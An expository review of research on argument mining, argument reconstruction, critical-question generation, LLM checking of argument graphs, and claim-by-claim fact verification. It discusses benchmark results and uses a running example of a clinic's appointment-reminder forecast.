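Argument mining means finding which statements in a text are reasons for which others. A list of sub-claims does not show this. The widest recent test of argument mining is *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11 language models on 46 tasks collected from 33 existing datasets. Sixteen of the tasks involve argument mining, such as marking where each argumentative statement begins and ends, labelling it as a premise or a claim, and deciding whether one statement supports or attacks another.

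The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best on argument mining, scoring 0.54 with instructions alone and 0.60 with four added examples. Asking it to reason step by step worked no better on mining than instructions alone, and lowered its score on tasks such as spotting fallacies from 0.56 to 0.47. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

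Marking the boundaries of statements was especially hard. On one dataset of web texts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.21, and the best model trained on that dataset scored 0.27. But a segment counts as correct only if it matches the annotators' segment exactly, so a low score can mean that a model misread the argument or merely that it cut the text in a slightly different place. For example, if an annotator starts the clinic's evidence at "missed appointments fell" and the model starts it one word earlier, at "because", the model's segment counts as wrong.

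Pirozelli and colleagues, whose sprinkler example appeared above, tested a system under both strict and lenient scoring. The system builds an argument graph through a series of prompts. It lists the argumentative statements, picks the main conclusion, and identifies which other statements directly support or attack it. It then repeats this last step for each statement it adds. It can add only statements it has not yet used, so the graph cannot contain a loop. Optional steps separate premises that work only together from those that give independent reasons, add implicit premises, and look for undercutters.

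The first test compared the system's graphs with 42 diagrams from a textbook on argumentation, allowing for small differences in wording. The system identified the main conclusion correctly in 92.5% of cases and scored 0.76 for finding the statements. It got 81% of the links right, excluding arguments where the system and the textbook had fewer than two statements in common. Some of its apparent errors were defensible, such as keeping together two sentences that the textbook separated.

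The texts averaged only about 330 characters. Results were far worse on two standard datasets that require exact matches. The score for finding statements was 0.60 on abstracts of medical trials and 0.33 on longer student essays. Scores for finding links were lower, at 0.21 on the abstracts and 0.004 on the essays, because a link counts only if the statements at both ends also match.

When the researchers gave the system the annotators' statements, its score for links rose to 0.52 on the abstracts and 0.23 on the essays. Much of the failure therefore came from the difficulty of matching exact statement boundaries, but in the essays the system still linked most statements differently from the annotators. The paper compares the 0.52 with 0.40 for an earlier system trained on such data. This comparison may favor the new system, since the earlier one seems to have had to find the statements itself.

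The people who labelled the European Parliament debates often disagreed about the links, and a system shouldn't be expected to match one annotator's links much better than a second annotator would. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed considerable differences between the graphs their system produced on different runs. They scored only one graph per text, so their results don't show how much the quality varies between runs.

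### Adding the premises that make an argument valid

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the reconstructed argument to be valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Its engine, GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), rewrites a text as a list of stated and unstated premises followed by a conclusion.

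GAAR first looks for fallacies, since a faithful reconstruction of bad reasoning should preserve its faults. A language model then drafts the premises and conclusion and translates them into logical formulas. A solver, a program that works out mechanically what formulas imply, tests whether the argument is valid and removes premises that no proof needs. Arguments with a formal fallacy skip the validity test because they are invalid by definition. The model then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If the draft fails either the solver's test or the model's, GAAR tries again.

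The test of accuracy identifies premises that are too general. For example, an author may assume that one medicine relieves cold symptoms, while the draft includes the premise that all medicines do. The broader premise would also make the argument valid, but the author never relied on it.

Most everyday arguments aren't deductive, so GAAR makes them valid by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. For the clinic, this would be "If missed appointments fell by 30% in the trial and this clinic's patients are similar, reminders will cut missed appointments here by about 30%." The added premise makes the argument valid but no more convincing. The clinic's manager can now see the missing step and reject it, but the premise doesn't mention fees, phones or existing reminders, so it doesn't help her decide whether to reject it.

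All of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, largely because GAAR keeps revising a draft until it passes the solver's check. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model GAAR runs on, produced valid reconstructions in 59% of cases when it was only prompted for one, and GPT-5.2 did so in 81% at its highest reasoning setting.

The comparison of faithfulness to the original text is more informative, and its results are much closer. A judge model chose the more faithful reconstruction in each pair. Excluding ties, it preferred GPT-5.2's version to GAAR's in 48.8% of cases and the plainly prompted Claude's to GAAR's in 44.6%. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who reviewed a sample of its choices found 89.5% correct, so judge error could easily account for a margin of one or two percentage points. An older engine built for reviews of scientific papers won only 21.4% of its comparisons, a gap too wide for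 judge error to explain.

Ryu and colleagues also trained small models on GAAR's reconstructions. One scored 62.9 out of 100 on a legal-reasoning task, compared with 54.7 without them. This suggests that the reconstructions contain something useful, regardless of the judge's ratings. But training the same model on an older set of artificial logic exercises brought its score to 61.6, so most of the gain did not depend on GAAR.

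Across 3,175 texts, GAAR produced an average of about eight premises per argument, of which 41% were unstated. The share was 52% for arguments from a 2010 debating handbook and 38% for ordinary arguments written by language models. These are GAAR's own counts, and some of the unstated premises are probably connecting premises that it adds. Even so, checking only what a text states would probably miss much of what its argument needs.

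### Using critical questions to find assumptions

Critical questions can identify assumptions more specifically than a general connecting premise does. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) give the example of someone who was fine without sunscreen yesterday and so tells a friend that she doesn't need any today. The standard questions for an argument from analogy like this one are about whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter. Applying them here identifies three assumptions: the weather will be the same, the friend will spend as long in the sun, and her skin is similar.

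The clinic's forecast is also an argument from analogy, so the manager can use the same scheme to ask whether patients at both clinics miss appointments for the same reasons and whether both clinics lacked reminders beforehand. If either answer is no, the manager knows which part of the argument has failed.

Developers can automate this by putting the schemes into the prompt. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions. The model receives definitions of the schemes present in a text, with a template of questions for each, and generates a list of critical questions. With a second prompt, it then acts as a strict, sceptical judge and chooses the best three.

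Without such help, models often generate questions that don't help challenge an argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri prompted 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to write three questions about each of 34 texts. They counted a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 57% useful questions. Half of the questions from two other models followed one of two templates, one about how the speaker addressed some matter and the other about what evidence the speaker gave for a claim. Someone can ask for evidence about almost any claim without noticing the argument's assumptions.

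The 57% is probably too low because the scoring method counted some useful questions as useless. The researchers had collected about 22 reference questions per text, and journalists and fact-checkers had labelled each one as useful or not. An automatic method found the reference question closest to each new question and copied its label. About 35% of new questions matched no reference question, and the method counted all of them as useless. The researchers then added the questions from all 13 competition entries, which raised the average to about 69 per text, but the method still missed 5% of the useful questions.

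Asking a language model to label the questions directly, without a reference list, did not work either. Agreement with the human labels never exceeded 0.1 on Cohen's kappa, barely better than chance. The human annotators reached 0.54 with each other, so they also often disagreed about which questions were useful.

A longer list would not solve the problem, because more than one set of assumptions can complete the same argument. To complete the clinic's argument, one reader might assume that trial results generally carry over to clinics with similar patients. Another might make the much weaker assumption that this result carries over to this clinic. A third might divide that weaker assumption into four, about the fee, the phones, the existing reminders and the reasons for missing appointments. None of them has made a mistake, but a score based on one reader's list would penalise the other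 two.

Pirozelli and colleagues asked two people to rate whether the system's implicit premises were adequate, missing or redundant, and accepted interpretations that differed from the textbook's. The average rating was 2.86 out of 3. One of the arguments was that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the premises that the college will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow its orders. Both are reasonable, and the ratings show that the two raters usually found such additions acceptable, but they can't show that the system found every assumption a critic would want to attack.

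Automatic similarity measures are a poor substitute for such ratings. Ajjour and colleagues score generated warrants, counterarguments and other texts by how close they are in meaning to a reference text. Average scores were between 0.79 and 0.87 for every model and prompt style. People also rated how well counterarguments from two of the models argued, on a five-point scale. The two models averaged 3.5 and 2.3, but their similarity scores were 0.83 and 0.79, respectively.

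### Checking the graph before using it

Once a model has produced a graph, another model often reviews it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested how well this works in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They took 112 short texts with graphs drawn by human annotators and made damaged copies of the graphs. Each damaged copy had one of four defects: a missing required field, two items with the same identifier, a link to a statement that did not exist, or statements that supported one another in a circle. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed every graph three times.

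The reviewer found 96 to 100% of the defects of each type in at least one of its three runs. It also flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of the undamaged graphs changed between runs on identical input. An ordinary program that checks for the same defects makes neither mistake and takes about a millisecond, compared with almost three seconds for the reviewer.

Wrongly rejecting 9.8% of sound graphs matters more when most graphs are sound. If 50 of 1,000 graphs had such a defect, the reviewer would catch nearly all 50 but would also reject about 93 of the 950 sound ones, so about two in three rejections would be mistaken. If a system sent every rejected graph back for revision, most of the revisions would be to graphs that were already sound.

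The reviewer objected to 13.8% of graphs with undercutters and 5.6% of the rest. It sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as support for that argument. A model that made the same mistake about the other clinic's fee would count the fee in favour of the forecast.

Ordinary programs can check only what the designers of the format have specified. When Gemini produced its own graphs, it never entered a forbidden value in a field with a fixed list of options. But the format had no list of argumentation schemes for the program or the reviewer to check names against, and in 27 of 385 arguments the model entered something that was not a scheme.

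Bąba and Chudziak propose running the cheap and exact checks first, and using less predictable ones only for what remains.

| Order | Check | What it decides | Tested in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary program | Whether fields, identifiers and links are in order, whether there are loops, and whether each statement occurs in the source | Yes, on the four types of defect |
| 2 | Solver | Whether a semantics can evaluate the graph, and whether its main claim is accepted | No |
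| 3 | Language model | Whether the links and schemes fit the text | No; the reviewer's test covered only structural defects |
| 4 | Debate between models | Cases about which the system is uncertain | No |
| 5 | Person | Cases that the debate leaves unresolved | No |

The case for the first step is strong, at least for graphs like these, which had three to ten nodes. Language models may miss more loops in larger graphs, which would make an exact check even more useful. But all four defects were structural, and a graph can pass the first step even if it links the trial's result to the wrong conclusion.

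The solver stage is only a proposal. It would translate each graph into ASPIC+ and compute the grounded set, block any graph it could not evaluate, and flag any graph whose main claim was rejected or undecided. Some flags would be false alarms, as when the clinic's registration forms and waiting-room survey disagreed and the forecast was undecided even though the graph represented the disagreement correctly. The solver stage would therefore pass flagged graphs to the language model with a note of the problem instead of rejecting them. It would also miss some bad graphs, such as one that left out the other clinic's fee.

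## Does checking an answer claim by claim make the verdict more accurate?

In published comparisons, checking an answer one sub-claim at a time has sometimes raised the verdict's accuracy by a few points and sometimes lowered it by more. Splitting can help because a short statement is easier to check than a long one. It seems to help most when the verifier is weak, or when each sub-claim comes with its own evidence and a reliable judgement of whether it is true.

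### The four steps

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe decompose-then-verify as four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into sub-claims.
2. A search program retrieves evidence for each sub-claim. In their experiments, this is the top three Wikipedia articles or the top ten Google results.
3. A verifier gives each sub-claim a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it.
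4. A rule combines the scores into a verdict on the whole text.

Two early systems used the method to measure how often language models get facts wrong. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits machine-written biographies into atomic facts and reports the share that the evidence supports. According to *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei et al., 2024) runs a Google search for each fact and rates the facts one by one, as *CREDENCE* (2026) describes.

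Mistakes have a fairly small effect on a score that reports the share of supported facts. Suppose a biography contains 40 facts, 30 of them true, and the verifier judges each fact correctly 95% of the time. On average, it accepts 28.5 true facts and 0.5 false ones, so the biography scores 72.5% instead of 75%. A few bad splits also have little effect. The corrections that Kartáč and colleagues made to their veterinary splits changed scores by an average of only 0.006 across the whole sample.

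The verifier's mistakes matter more when deciding whether one complex claim is true. A claim that joins several facts is true only if all of them are, so the usual rule is to accept it only if the verifier accepts every part. If all 40 facts in the biography were true and the verifier's mistakes were independent, it would accept all 40 only about 13% of the time.

### How small errors add up

The clinic's manager might check the claim that missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% in a trial of text-message reminders at another clinic with similar patients. The claim has four parts, which are the type of reminder, the similarity of the patients and the two percentages. Suppose again that the verifier is right about each part 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that the claim passes only if all four parts pass.

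If all four parts are true, the verifier accepts the claim with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so it rejects almost one true claim in five. If exactly one part is false, the verifier accepts the claim only if it misses the false part and judges the other three correctly. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.04, so it rejects the claim about 96% of the time.

The verifier flags only the false part about 81% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it rejects the claim but wrongly flags at least one true part, which would mislead the manager about what is wrong.

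The more parts a claim has, the more often the verifier rejects true claims:

| Number of parts | True claims accepted | Claims with one false part rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 89% |
| 8 | 66% | 97% | 81% |
| 16 | 44% | 98% | 71% |

The last column shows balanced accuracy, the measure used in most of the experiments below. Guessing gives 50%. A verifier that judged the whole four-part claim at once with 90% balanced accuracy would do slightly better than one that judged each part with 95% accuracy. Splitting therefore improves the verdict only if the parts are sufficiently easier to judge than the whole. If the verifier judged each part with 99% accuracy, its balanced accuracy on the four-part claim would be about 98%.

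In practice, a verifier's errors on different sub-claims are not independent. If the search returned a report on a different trial, and the verifier checks all four sub-claims against that report, it will probably reject all four. Sub-claims can also overlap, and a verifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge those that overlap with it. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, rated the sub-claims from several methods and found that FActScore's almost always overlapped.

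A verifier wrongly rejects fewer true claims when its errors fall on the same claims than when they are spread across different ones. If it is right about each part 95% of the time, it accepts between 80% and 95% of true four-part claims. It accepts 80% if it never makes two errors on the same claim, and 95% if it misjudges all four parts whenever it misjudges one. It also rejects at least 95% of claims with one false part.

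More seriously, a verifier may be much better at recognising true sub-claims than false ones. If 90% of sub-claims are true, a verifier that accepts all of them is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

The verdict also depends on how the scores for the parts are combined. Under the strict rule, one mistaken rejection makes the system reject a true claim, so Hu and colleagues instead take the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that low scores pull down sharply, and accept the text if the result is above 0.5. Suppose three parts score 0.95 and a fourth, which is false, scores 0.1. The harmonic mean is 0.30, so the system rejects the text. With nine parts at 0.95 and a false tenth part at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.51 and the system accepts it. If the false part scored 0.01 instead, the harmonic mean would be 0.09 and the system would reject the text. The verdict on a long text can therefore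 depend on whether the verifier tends to give moderate or extreme scores.

### Why the experiments disagree

Tang and colleagues tested splitting while keeping the evidence the same. They combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark with about 13,000 test items, each pairing a claim with a document. They then compared checking each claim whole with splitting it into atomic facts, usually two to four, and requiring the document to support all of them. (One dataset already consisted of atomic facts, so they left it as it was.)

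Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost of running it on the test set from $107 to $212. For seven smaller verifiers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Because splitting multiplied time and cost by two to four, depending on the dataset, Tang and colleagues advised against it until it brought a clear gain in accuracy.

A good verifier might already check each fact when given the whole sentence, which would explain GPT-4's result. In an example from the paper, a summary of an interview states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert interviewed accepts weather as an excuse, but not labour problems. Splitting the sentence isolates the unsupported claim that experts disagree with the airlines about weather, but a careful reader can notice the mistake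 without splitting it.

Tang and colleagues trained small models to do this, using artificial examples in which a single unsupported fact made the whole claim unsupported. Their best model scored 74.7% on whole claims, close to GPT-4's score, and 73.3% when they split the claims.

Their experiment measures only whether splitting helps a verifier judge evidence it already has. Tang and colleagues note that splitting may still be necessary for a search program to find that evidence. Hu and colleagues tested the effects on search and judgement together by running a separate search for each sub-claim. They compared checking the text whole with three ways of splitting it, taken from FActScore, VeriScore and a third system. FActScore's method produces the most sub-claims and VeriScore's the fewest, because VeriScore extracts only verifiable statements. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

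| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore splits | WiCE splits | FActScore splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

The largest gain from splitting is 2.1 points and the largest loss is 8.9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weaker verifiers and harms stronger ones. They also cite an earlier study in which splitting made ChatGPT more accurate and GPT-4 less accurate. Their explanation is that simpler statements are easier to judge, but each additional sub-claim can introduce a bad split or a bad search result. The simpler statements help a weak verifier enough to make up for these errors, but may not help a strong one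 enough. Longer texts give splitting more to simplify, which may be why MiniCheck gained from it on ChatGPT's answers and lost on single claims. But as the number of sub-claims rises, the added errors eventually outweigh the benefit.

The explanation fits the arithmetic above, but the evidence for it is modest. AlignScore was barely better than guessing on whole claims, so its gain of about two points doesn't make it a useful verifier. For MiniCheck on ChatGPT's answers, the F1 score rose from 48 to about 68 with all three methods, while balanced accuracy hardly changed. This suggests splitting mainly changed how often MiniCheck returned each verdict, rather than how well it distinguished supported from unsupported answers.

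To explain the losses, Hu and colleagues read cases in which checking the whole text gave the right verdict and splitting it gave the wrong one. They found four kinds of error: sub-claims that lacked necessary context, vague sub-claims, needless repetition or fragmentation, and changes of meaning. One example is an answer about the development problems of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. VeriScore's method left out everything about what the aircraft's success depends on. FActScore's method kept this information, but one of its sub-claims was "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military," which doesn't name the aircraft and so makes it hard to search for evidence.

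Hu and colleagues repaired some of this damage by prompting a language model to look for such errors in each split and rewrite the split. On ChatGPT's answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised the balanced accuracy of FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for checking whole answers. Most of the original loss therefore came from bad splits. On a set of political claims, however, the same repair added only half a point.

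GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are the most capable verifiers in these comparisons, and both are far behind the models of late 2026. If splitting continues to help stronger verifiers less, current models should gain little accuracy from splitting a short claim when they already have the right document. This prediction extrapolates from a few older models and does not cover long answers that need evidence from many sources. Current models may also make fewer of the splitting errors that caused some of the losses.

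### Training the splitter

If verifiers differ in how much they can judge at once, a system could adjust the size of sub-claims to suit its verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims of different sizes. They started with single facts about people and their works, joined them in pairs, then joined the pairs, and so on up to 16 facts per claim. They also split some facts further, into near-trivial statements such as that a poetry collection exists.

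For each claim size, they measured the verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with retrieved evidence was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model they had trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims that combined four facts.

They then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it alone, and rewarded it when the verifier became more confident after a split. They used confidence because nobody had labelled the new sub-claims as true or false, and because confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across their test conditions.

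The abstract reports an average accuracy gain of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the results table shows that this applies only to claims from the search assistant Perplexity. On ChatGPT's claims, the learned method, which is trained to increase the verifier's confidence, did so without improving its accuracy. For ChatGPT claims that combined four facts, with retrieved evidence, it produced the highest confidence of the five methods but the lowest accuracy, at 0.65 compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the verifier, which they consider too weak for ChatGPT's more complex claims.

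Magomere and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding their splitter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for more than one thing. For each sentence, the splitter identifies the part that can be verified, adds missing context, notes relations such as cause or comparison, and then writes the sub-claims. It was first trained on about 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. A second stage of training rewarded it for correct formatting, for sub-claims that led the verifier close to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of qualities judged by another language model.

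Across six test settings, verdicts made with this splitter had an average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts) of 71.8 out of 100. The same model scored 69.2 with the prompt alone, FActScore's method scored 65.5, and Lu and colleagues' method scored 65.9. Training mattered more than size, since a model with 405 billion parameters scored 71.1 with the same prompt. The trained splitter also needed far fewer searches and judgements than FActScore's method, because it produced about eight sub-claims per text instead of 23.

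The checklist seems to have been important. When Magomere and colleagues trained the model only on formatting and the verifier's results, it produced fewer sub-claims and did better on biographical claims like those in its training data. But its score on ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions fell from 68.6 to 64.9, which was below its score without training.

These comparisons show that the trained splitter is better than other splitters, but they don't include checking the text whole. The two approaches can be compared roughly on the general-knowledge answers, where Hu and colleagues used the same verifier in what Magomere and colleagues describe as a similar set-up. Balanced accuracy was 56.8% for whole answers and 56.4% with the trained splitter. F1 was much higher with the trained splitter (67, against 48 for whole answers), but it was also much higher with the untrained methods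 that Hu and colleagues tested.

The system still did poorly on long answers. On answers from Bing Chat, which the trained splitter divided into about 31 sub-claims each, it accepted 61% of supported answers and rejected 50% of unsupported ones. Lu and colleagues' method, which hardly split these answers, accepted 94% of the supported answers and rejected 8% of the unsupported ones. Neither result is much better than guessing. When Magomere and colleagues replaced the verifier with one that gives more extreme scores, the system rejected too many answers and its macro-F1 fell from 59 to 19. This is consistent with the harmonic mean letting a single very low score cause a long answer to be rejected.

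Even a good split may not make the verdict more accurate. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) trained a splitter to produce sub-claims that were complete, faithful to the original and free of overlap. By his own automatic measures, almost 99% of its sub-claims were faithful. Yet when he tested it with seven verifiers on Tang and colleagues' benchmark, all seven scored lower than they had on whole claims. The best verifier fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the drop to the rule that a claim passes only if every sub-claim does, because a split can include minor details that are hard to verify.

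### Giving each sub-claim its own evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (February 2026), Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues argue that earlier results conflict partly because researchers paid too little attention to which evidence accompanies each sub-claim. Many systems split the claim but give the verifier the same documents for every part. To test whether this matters, Akhter and colleagues needed claims for which someone had already found the right evidence for each part.

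The researchers started with rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, and kept 399 complex claims. GPT-3.5 split these into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students then read news articles published within two days of each event. They labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label. They found 58% of the sub-claims true, 34% unverified and 8% false.

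Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, then classified each whole claim as true or false. Akhter and colleagues excluded whole claims that were unverified. They varied the evidence, giving the model either the same articles after every sub-claim or only the sentences that the students had marked for that sub-claim. They also varied the labels, giving it the students' labels, labels predicted by another model, or none.

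| What Qwen3-14B received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, no labels | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence, no labels | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, students' labels | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence, students' labels | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.441 |
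| Sub-claims, matched evidence, labels predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, labels predicted by a graph network | 0.442 | 0.440 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence, labels predicted by a graph network | 0.584 | 0.596 |

Splitting helped most when the model had both matched evidence and the students' labels. It raised macro-F1 by about six points and balanced accuracy by about five, gains too large to attribute to chance. With the same labels but repeated evidence, macro-F1 rose by only about two points, which could be due to chance.

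But with matched evidence and no labels, macro-F1 was lower than for the whole claim and lower than with repeated evidence. The best result therefore depends partly on telling the model which parts of the claim are true, which a verifier is supposed to work out. It also depends on people having picked the right sentences.

A real system has no such labels and usually no matched evidence. Akhter and colleagues tested this situation on two other datasets, splitting the claims and repeating the evidence without labels. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the results hardly changed. On 1,181 claims from a broad fact-checking collection, where each claim had several sources, macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688. On the rumours, however, both measures rose slightly. Repeating the evidence is therefore not always harmful, but there is little reason to split a claim if the evidence is only repeated.

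When the evidence was repeated, predicted labels gave much worse results than the students' labels, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. With matched evidence, the two sets of labels gave fairly similar results. These comparisons are less certain than the rest because the predicted labels seem to cover only a test set of 240 sub-claims, about a fifth of the total.

The two models that predicted the labels made different mistakes. Qwen3-14B labelled 16% of the sub-claims unverified. It found 31% of the false sub-claims, but only 28% of the sub-claims it labelled false were false. The graph network, a smaller model that links tweets to news articles, labelled 35% unverified and found only 4% of the false sub-claims. Its labels were worse overall, with a macro-F1 of 46 out of 100 compared with 57 for Qwen3-14B. But with matched evidence, the verdicts based on its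 labels had a macro-F1 only about one point lower than those based on Qwen3-14B's.

Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less harm than a confident mistake. This makes sense when another model has to combine the labels. If a verifier finds no evidence about the similarity of the clinic's patients, labeling that sub-claim unverified leaves the question open, while labeling it false may lead the final model to reject a true claim.

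However, the experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The graph network's verdicts were only about as good as Qwen3-14B's, and its macro-F1 varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.12). The two models also differ in ways other than how readily they abstain, so abstaining may not explain the results. A better test would change only how readily a single verifier abstains. It would also allow "unverified" as a final verdict. Akhter and colleagues did not, so their experiment could not credit a system for rightly declining to decide.

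Qwen3-14B's balanced accuracy in judging whole claims was only 66%, even when it was given the matched evidence and the students' labels marking each part of a claim as true, false or unverified.

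## If every part is supported, does the conclusion follow?

Even if the clinic's manager finds a source for every sub-claim in the model's answer, including the one about similar patients, the forecast can still be wrong. The answer may omit an objection, the sources may be incompatible, or the evidence may support less than the answer claims.

The missing objection could be the other clinic's fee, which undercuts the forecast without making any sub-claim false.

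The sources could also describe different events. One paper might report that patients at a hospital clinic missed 20% of appointments before reminders, and another that patients at a dental practice missed 14% after them. If the sub-claims don't name the place, both count as supported, even if reminders changed nothing at either place.

Even a well-reported trial may support only a weaker claim than the conclusion drawn from it. With 2,000 appointments in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the cut in missed appointments runs from about 20% to 39%. With 200, it runs from a 55% cut to a 9% rise. The trial report fully supports the claim that missed appointments fell in the trial, but not the claim that reminders will cut them by about 30% here.

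### How often the cited text supports the claim

Dey and Collomosse measure the warrant gap between correct and justified verdicts with the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP). WSP is the share of a system's "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim. They test entailment with a natural language inference (NLI) model and count a verdict without a usable citation as a failure.

They tested three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, and added a 14-billion-parameter model for some comparisons. In FEVER and SciFact, a single passage usually settles a claim. The other two datasets, 5PILS and DP, supply evidence from several retrieved documents, so a system can wrongly combine passages about different events.

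When asked directly for a verdict and a citation, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 67.4% of the DP claims, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that entailed the claim. The first percentage is of all the DP claims, and the second is only of those the model labeled "supported".

The 29.7% is probably too low. On FEVER and SciFact, where human annotators had marked the right evidence, the NLI model passed only 59% of the justified "supported" verdicts from direct prompting and 8% of the unjustified ones. If those rates also held on DP, about 43% of Llama's "supported" verdicts would be justified.

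One possible remedy is to make the model show which part of the claim each passage supports. Dey and Collomosse had the models fill slots for who, what, when, where, why and how with exact quotes from the passages, then combined the slots into a verdict. This lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 points. A date or place on its own fits many events, so a model can easily misjudge a slot, and the error then affects the verdict.

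Their method, SIFT, adds a step in which the model rereads the evidence, compares it with the whole claim, and changes the verdict if a quoted passage clearly supports or contradicts the claim. The slots had lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and this step recovered 53.2% of that loss. The table gives accuracy first and WSP second, both in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Direct answer | Fixed slots | Slots and rereading | Atomic facts |
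|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DP | 67.4 / 29.7 | 51.4 / 72.5 | 53.8 / 68.1 | 60.0 / 64.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FEVER | 88.7 / 49.7 | 61.1 / 50.5 | 78.7 / 59.3 | 93.3 / 68.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, FEVER | 88.2 / 68.7 | 64.6 / 56.1 | 84.5 / 72.6 | 87.2 / 71.0 |

The last column comes from a robustness check in which the models split each claim into as many atomic facts as it contained. Compared with direct answers, accuracy rose in six of the 12 combinations and fell in the other six, with the largest loss, 7.4 points, for Llama on DP. WSP rose in all 12. The rigid slots therefore caused the largest losses, and flexible splitting produced better-supported verdicts without lowering average accuracy.

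Dey and Collomosse kept the slots because their final check depends on them. The check is a fixed rule that compares the verdict with NLI scores for every three-sentence stretch of the evidence, and it can reject support pieced together from several documents. It raised WSP in 10 of the 12 combinations and accuracy in nine, although only three of the accuracy gains were statistically significant. The rule uses the same NLI model that computes WSP, which could have inflated the WSP gains. But when they recalculated WSP with the MiniCheck verifier in 16 comparisons, which included the larger model, the check still improved it in 13.

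The rule can't recover a passage that the model never extracted, so many citations about the wrong person, event or quantity remained. The method also doesn't address undercutters that the cited text omits. If the text left out the fee, WSP would still count the sub-claim about the trial's percentages as warranted.

### Checking each step against its premises

Other methods check the inference itself. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A language model first lists each step's premises, which are the earlier steps it directly relies on. The model then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and checks whether the step follows logically from its premises. For the logic check, the model sees only those premises, so the rest of the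 solution can't distract it.

Finally, a program follows the links between steps. If a step is sound but depends on a faulty one, the program labels it an accumulation error. In the clinic's answer, the forecast would depend on the two percentages and on the patients being similar. If the patients weren't similar, the program would flag the forecast too.

The table shows how often GPT-4o classified steps correctly in wrong solutions to school maths problems, in per cent.

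| Type of step | Whole solution shown | Only premises shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Contains its own error | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Sound, but depends on an error | 13.2 | 44.9 |

The large gain in the last row comes partly from the design, since the program follows the links automatically once the model has found the original error. The stricter check had a serious drawback for small models. On correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91% to 51% because it began to find errors that weren't there. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. When the researchers inspected 71 samples, they disagreed with four of its premise labels and five of its error labels.

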